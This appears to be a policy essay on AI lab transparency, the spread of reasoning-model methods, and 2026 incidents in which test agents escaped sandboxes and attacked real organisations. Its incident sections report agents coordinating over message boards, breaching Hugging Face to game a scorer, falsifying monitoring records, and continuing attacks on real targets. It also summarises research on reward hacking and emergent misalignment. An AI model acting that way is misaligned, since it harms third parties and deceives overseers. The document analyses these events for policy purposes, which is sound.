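Much of the information forecasters want is not public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used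 and the effects of their models after release.

Computing power is a basic input to many forecasts. The AI Futures Project could not confidently tell whether its prediction about the largest training run had come true, because companies had disclosed too little. Better disclosure would have helped it check its model of progress, even if the published test scores had stayed the same.

Forecasters can't see companies' unreleased models either. From August to October 2026, METR's staff worked with data inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to comparing outside and inside forecasts, because the same people formed a view both before and after they gained access.

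METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who saw only public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

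The unreleased models explain only part of the revision. Anthropic's public document on its Haiku 5.5 model had already reported a 1.7-times speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are not clearly different. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

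Readers can't check what else changed METR's view, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The company disclosed how fast it was moving but withheld the reasons, roughly in line with Bostrom's distinction between capabilities and technical detail. But a forecaster needs some of those reasons to judge whether the acceleration will last.

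A second document shows that the missing information can affect a judgement about danger. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

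The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models. The first finished training in July and the last in September or October, so when METR published in early November, public results were up to four months out of date. Rivals would notice a change of pace at Anthropic only after a similar delay, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay makes restraint harder to sustain.

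### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. It also published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning.

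OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or training data for o1. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but showed ordinary users only summaries. One reason it gave was competitive advantage.

Rivals followed quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after the announcement. Alibaba released one later that month, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, slightly more than the 79.2% that OpenAI's December version of o1 solved. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a model with a similar score.

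The timing suggests that the announcement mattered, and DeepSeek credits o1 in its paper with being first to improve answers by lengthening the reasoning. But in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published an important part of the method, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, along with results in mathematics. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek might have built R1 without o1, though possibly later.

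A demonstration and a published method help a rival in different ways. Suppose a team has four promising approaches, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. Testing them in random order, the team needs five months on average to find the one that works. A published method cuts this to two months. A demonstration that doesn't reveal which one works does not shorten the search, but it stops the team from giving up after two or three failures, and it may persuade managers or outside investors to fund the search.

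After OpenAI released o1, many outside researchers guessed that it had used a search through possible lines of reasoning, or a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek, a rival, tried both and reported in the R1 paper that neither had worked well for it. Firms in Akcigit and Liu's model keep such dead ends to themselves, but DeepSeek's publication saved other researchers from repeating the work.

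DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by starting from an existing language model and rewarding little more than correct final answers in a set format. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a number game for about $30, and researchers in Hong Kong reproduced it with a small model and 8,000 mathematics problems. Hugging Face began an open project to rebuild the code and data that DeepSeek had not released.

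The early copies were far less capable than R1. Many used Alibaba's Qwen models, and researchers later found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, so part of the copies' gain may have come from abilities the models already had.

DeepSeek's results were hard to match even with the paper. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a straightforward version of the method brought a medium-sized model to only 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. They found several improvements, reached 50%, and published how they did it. The details missing from DeepSeek's paper had delayed other researchers by weeks or months, but they knew from the paper which approach to pursue.

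### Copying outputs and hiring people

A rival can also learn from a model's outputs through distillation, which means training one model on answers that a stronger one has written. In DeepSeek's paper, R1's outputs helped a smaller model more than R1's method did. The medium-sized model that reached 47% through reinforcement learning reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on reasoning that R1 had written.

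OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made this kind of copying harder. Some developers left their models' reasoning visible, and others used it for training. In January 2025, for example, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere collected 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model and trained an existing open model on them for less than $50 in computing costs. The resulting model beat the preview version of o1 on some mathematics tests.

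OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that month that it had seen signs of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained some text written by OpenAI's models. The public evidence doesn't settle how much OpenAI's outputs contributed to R1. If they contributed a great deal, the cause was customers' access to OpenAI's product, and keeping every test score secret would not have prevented it.

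Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. This probably explains less about DeepSeek than about American companies, whose employees often move between them. A 2025 Hoover Institution analysis found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, though about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution.

OpenAI's openness about o1 can therefore explain why several companies turned to long reasoning at about the same time, but not how they made it work. DeepSeek's openness about science and code then had a much more direct effect, because it gave researchers with little money a working method to start from.

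OpenAI published a safety assessment alongside o1 that raised its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to medium. DeepSeek took up the capability that OpenAI had demonstrated, but its January 2025 paper on R1 doesn't show that it followed up on the safety assessment. The paper describes some training to make R1 harmless but reports no tests for such dangerous capabilities, though DeepSeek may have run tests privately.

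R1 in turn put pressure on OpenAI. On 27 January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The next model, o3-mini, appeared four days later, but OpenAI had already promised it for the end of January, so his statement is better evidence that OpenAI intended to speed up than that it did. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days for some models, and people familiar with the testing blamed competition. Many rivals were releasing models by then, so we can't attribute the shorter tests to R1 alone.

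### How far followers are behind

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. In late 2024 it estimated a gap of about a year, but it used a different method then, so the gap may have narrowed less than the two estimates suggest. R1 also came just over four months after o1 was announced.

A gap in test scores may understate the real gap in capabilities. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports a similar lag for Chinese models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But it calls it doubtful that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview already existed, as a four-month lag would imply. Followers may do better on well-known tests than on other work, since they know what the tests contain. The index also compares released models. If a follower's best public model is four months behind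 the leader's, but the leader has an internal model three months ahead of its public one and the follower is holding nothing back, the follower is seven months behind.

The lag also doesn't show why followers keep up. Companies became less transparent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet followers do not seem to have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence, because the index covers much that would be useless to a rival, such as a model's effects on its users. Still, it suggests that a company can disclose much less about its models without gaining a longer lead, as long as rivals can see that something works, buy access to it and read one another's papers.

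Bostrom's careful developer needed six months to make its system safe, so a seven-month lead over open models would be just enough. But the AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in its scenario. None of them could have taken those six months without being overtaken, unless its rivals had paused as well.

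## What AI developers learned from disclosed incidents and safety findings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged incidents of their own. The companies published dates for much of what they did, so we can trace how warnings passed between developers and who acted on them.

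### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had its own warnings two months before the break-in. According to its technical report, the first came on 8 May, when an agent in training couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but more of them found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the shared notes and the internet access at about that time.

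On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, reported a flaw to Artifactory's maker, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

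Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. It discovered its agents' role only after another alarm on 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's investigation therefore helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, although the disclosure hadn't started OpenAI's search.

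Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It says the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July didn't realise that the agents had been communicating or why this mattered. So a warning can fail to reach the right people even within one company, where competition gives no one a reason to hide it.

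Information about capabilities hadn't been enough either. The developers knew that their models could attack computer systems, yet they did not adequately protect systems outside their tests. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI writes that the incident implied these abilities extended to real systems. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Fortune she was surprised that developers who had tested their agents' capabilities for so long had not anticipated such incidents (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

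### How the warning spread

Anthropic provides the clearest case of one developer's disclosure leading another to find a danger. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began reviewing its past tests on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. It halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest dating to April, and it published them on 30 July.

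In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but Irregular, a contractor that provided the test environment, had left a connection open by mistake. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 potential targets and broke into one company's application.

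Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. OpenAI's disclosure was valuable because Anthropic learned from it what to look for. The two attacked organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the attacks, so they couldn't have warned Anthropic.

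OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment through a flaw nobody knew about, whereas Claude had gone through a connection that was already open. Anthropic checked more generally whether its models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. A search for OpenAI's exact flaw would have found nothing there. A warning can therefore help a developer whose systems fail in a different way, if the developer investigates the wider danger.

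OpenAI's announcement then seems to have led to the discovery of another OpenAI incident eight days later, through Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor the two companies share. Anthropic notified Irregular of its discovery on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) does not say in its post of 4 August whether Anthropic's discovery prompted Irregular to look, but the dates make this likely.

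| Developer | Incident | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A model breached a real website in a test by Irregular | Irregular | 4 August |
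| OpenAI and another developer | Models exceeded the limits of a UK AISI test that began on 25 July | UK AISI | By 4 August |
| Meta | A model breached a company in a test by Irregular | Not disclosed | 5 or 6 August |
| Google | A case from May | Not disclosed | September |

Meta's case became public when The Information reported it. Meta then confirmed it and promised a full account once it had the facts. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular may have found it during the same search, but neither company has said so. Google confirmed its case in September, too late to warn anyone about the incidents that summer. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, though this doesn't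 show that Irregular had any part in Google's case.

UK AISI's case shows that even a prominent warning may not change practice quickly. It began its test four days after OpenAI's announcement, with safeguards off and internet access left on so that the agents could work as a human attacker would. The instructions listed some systems the agents must not attack but didn't specify how they could use the internet. UK AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. UK AISI noticed the activity after three days and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August.

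Irregular was both a common source of failures and a channel through which developers could learn about those failures. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how the incidents drew attention to the contractor's role at several leading companies. A contractor that serves rivals can notice a problem they all share, even if they never talk to one another. But it has a commercial reason to disclose as little as possible about its own mistakes.

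Other developers could learn little from Irregular's later account of the incidents, which used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that outsiders couldn't check any of the account's claims. He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the confusion between a fictional company and a real one: human oversight, the real company's little-known web address, and the possibility that someone registers such an address after a test has been designed. These problems need different remedies, and checking the address again before each test would fix only the last. UK AISI, by contrast, named the models involved, counted the events, said when it detected them and promised an independent review.

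### What METR added

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

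According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that they were after solutions to the test. METR found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers.

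If the agents had only been looking for solutions, developers might have been able to prevent a similar attack by keeping solutions out of reach. METR's explanation suggests that developers should also find and remove impossible tasks, and train agents to stop when they can't finish a task honestly. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports METR's explanation. It reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

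METR also counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that more than 90% joined in. OpenAI's post quotes agents that refused, which might give the impression that opinion among the agents was divided. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then took part anyway.

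METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified some of the records of their actions, which developers use to monitor them. The examples it found were small, easy-to-spot tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, a developer that relied only on these records could miss something important. OpenAI's post from the same day discusses the agents' cheating and communication but not this tampering. The agents apparently did not try to falsify their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

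OpenAI largely set the limits of METR's investigation. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, leaving out the first message board in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR wasn't allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its plans to prevent another. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says no undisclosed removal was important to its conclusions. METR could not question the main model involved, and it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

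According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Other developers still depend on OpenAI's own account to answer both questions. Summarising the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) nevertheless praised OpenAI for setting a precedent by sharing so much data.

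METR took no payment for the investigation, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. METR acknowledges that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

### What the companies changed

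OpenAI introduced new safeguards, which it attributed partly to its own incident and partly to the capabilities of its next model, Astra. It said the work on these safeguards had significantly delayed its research. By 26 August, it had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began requiring monitoring of agents' reasoning during training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

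These measures show that a developer can respond to evidence of danger by slowing down, even while its rivals continue. But OpenAI was responding to evidence about its own models, after a public attack on another company. A rival that only reads about such an attack faces less public pressure and has less reason to think its own models would do the same.

Anthropic's response is therefore a better test of whether developers learn from others. The company stopped its cybersecurity tests, promised more continuous monitoring and closer checks on contractors, and urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. OpenAI later said it would review its arrangements for outside testing and bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers to discuss them. These steps all concern how companies test models, and neither company's account shows that a rival's incident led it to delay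 a release or give up a capability. Meta launched its first coding agent on 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, though it had presumably planned the launch earlier.

Companies may also draw the most convenient lesson from a rival's failure. Anthropic emphasised that its incidents resulted more from a badly configured test than from a model with the wrong aims. This explanation is partly persuasive, since Claude had been told that the internet was unavailable. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. Only the third, an unreleased model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign of improvement but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

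### Testing a rival's models

Rivals can also look for problems in each other's models before an incident occurs. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. All the models from both companies except o3 were sometimes sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users when they should have challenged them.

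OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safety training. In tests designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more errors. Each company thus saw a different balance between caution and usefulness from the one it had chosen. Mint also reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules.

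A rival company brings tests that a model's developer hasn't used. It has no commercial reason to overlook a failure, though it may have a reason to exaggerate one. The 2025 exercise reduced the risk of exaggeration because each company knew the other would publish too. But the companies had chosen the tests for their own purposes and were less familiar with running each other's models, so the results weren't a reliable ranking.

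It is harder to say what changed as a result. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released three weeks before publishing the results, was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and was harder to misuse. The company had been working on all three problems anyway, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's findings contributed. We could tell more if each company stated what it intended to change in response and the other repeated its tests on the next model.

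The two companies were negotiating a more formal arrangement in September 2026. According to Mint, which cites The Information, a legally binding agreement would let each company test the other's commercial models through the kind of connection software developers use, without keeping the other's data. Testing would then depend less on good relations between the companies. But because the agreement would cover only commercial models, such testing could not have revealed beforehand the danger of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

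### A finding that travelled between laboratories

Developers can also learn from research that reveals a general danger in how they train models. For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers such as praise for harming people or for AI ruling over humans about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

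In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become generally harmful, although the code was the same. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, not only its flaws. They had found the effect by accident while studying something else.

Most of these researchers worked outside the large AI companies. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to find a danger in a closed model without seeing its weights or source code. OpenAI then examined the internal workings of GPT-4o, which the researchers could not do.

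In June 2025, less than four months later, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues. They found patterns of activity inside the model that resembled a harmful character and became stronger after the bad training. When they strengthened one such pattern, the model's answers got worse, and when they weakened it, the answers improved. A little further training on good examples could largely reverse the damage, and in one case 120 examples were enough. OpenAI suggested that developers might watch for these patterns as an early warning during training.

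Anthropic took the idea further in November 2025 with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other bad behaviour. Anthropic said it had begun using this method to train Claude.

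This is a good example of the benefit Bostrom expected from openness about safety problems. Outsiders discovered a danger, one company explained part of it, and another found a related problem and changed its training. Nobody needed to publish a more capable model or describe a complete training method. But the remedy could encourage risk compensation, because a developer that expects cheating to do less harm may spend less effort removing opportunities to cheat.

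But publication did not prevent a related problem at OpenAI. The company studied the training that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It found that increasingly complex cheating had become more common during one run, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in a similar way when tested. By then OpenAI had itself studied how bad behaviour spreads, and Anthropic had specifically warned about cheating. The mechanism may have been different this time, so OpenAI might not have been able to predict exactly what would happen from the earlier papers, but they gave it a reason to treat cheating during training as more than a problem with test scores.

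### Did the exchanges speed up AI progress?

Rivals could learn from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack that its agents could work for long periods, divide up tasks and build on one another's discoveries. METR judged that the agents together reached some milestones that a similarly capable agent working alone probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. Another developer might conclude that it should train more agents to work together.

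OpenAI took steps to limit what rivals could learn. It allowed METR to print only 30 extracts from the agents' original reasoning and removed some figures, including details that would have shown the transcripts' length. Other developers can read about the agents' behaviour, but they can't reproduce the model from the report. The 2025 joint evaluation also used models that any customer could buy and revealed little about how the companies had built them.

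There is no public evidence that any of these exchanges made a rival's models more capable. This is only weak evidence that the exchanges were safe, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it had taken a useful idea from a competitor's incident report. The more visible effect was that OpenAI delayed its own research. METR's investigation and the joint evaluation therefore seem different from OpenAI's announcement of o1, after which several rivals soon released models with similar abilities.

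A developer given access to a rival's model for safety tests could also use what it learns to compete. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its commercial terms before the launch of GPT-5. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on programming and writing as well as safety. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute wasn't about the joint evaluation, but it shows why an agreement may need rules about who can use the results, because testers who keep no data would still remember how well a rival's model performed.

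### What developers have to report

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats this as evidence of a gap in the law.

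The definitions in the state's law, SB 53, help explain the decision. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve actual injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of these happened at Hugging Face. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to produce it. The Hugging Face case comes closer to this definition because the agents evaded controls and some falsified records of their actions. But METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and people can disagree about whether this deceived the developer or showed a higher risk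 of catastrophe.

Even if the law had applied, it might not have warned other developers in time. A company normally has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the law had covered near misses and OpenAI had treated the alarm of 27 June as one, its report would have been due by 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way. The reports are confidential, and the state publishes only an anonymised summary once a year. By contrast, Anthropic learned enough from OpenAI's public announcement to begin its review within two days.

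The European Union's AI Act places a broader duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the wider public or economy. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code that helps companies comply, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and ten days for a death.

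OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But according to GovAI, EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. So a report can help a regulator foresee a danger without other developers learning anything from it.

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which records companies must keep, and ways to identify which AI agent was responsible for an action. Governments could test giving companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan a fix, and someone would check whether they had carried it out and share the lessons.

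These proposals address several weaknesses in the 2026 cases. OpenAI's alarm in June would probably have counted as a near miss, and a required investigation could have examined the safeguards and training that METR had to leave out. But near misses may be very common in AI testing. If companies had to report every attempt by an agent to evade a restriction, the few important reports might be hard to find. A useful rule would need to distinguish a harmless failed attempt from one that reveals a new danger.

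### Private channels between rivals

Some information may never need to become public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by March 2025. That month, the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another about weaknesses in AI systems, threats to them and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

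This channel is confidential, like the exchange that American nuclear plants run through INPO, so outsiders can't check how often members use it or whether they act on what they hear. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its July review, and mentions no private warning through the forum. The forum may still have played a part, but the public announcement evidently gave Anthropic a reason to act that earlier exchanges had not.

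Competition law may discourage companies from sharing more. Rivals that exchange plans or agree to delay products can break laws against restricting competition, even if they say they are acting for safety. In September 2026, the American senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass it before the end of the year. No new law had passed by late November.

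OpenAI doesn't think it needs the exemption for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the talks had been going on for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable, they appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow development. That may be why Lehane is confident, since an agreement among the leading companies to delay their products would raise a much harder legal question than a warning about a faulty test environment.

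The same three companies were also planning a body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could help if it gave developers a common definition of an incident and a list of details to record. It would be more like INPO if it also sent inspectors to check whether members had acted on warnings. If only the three founders belonged, it would leave out Meta, whose model had attacked another company during a test by the same contractor.
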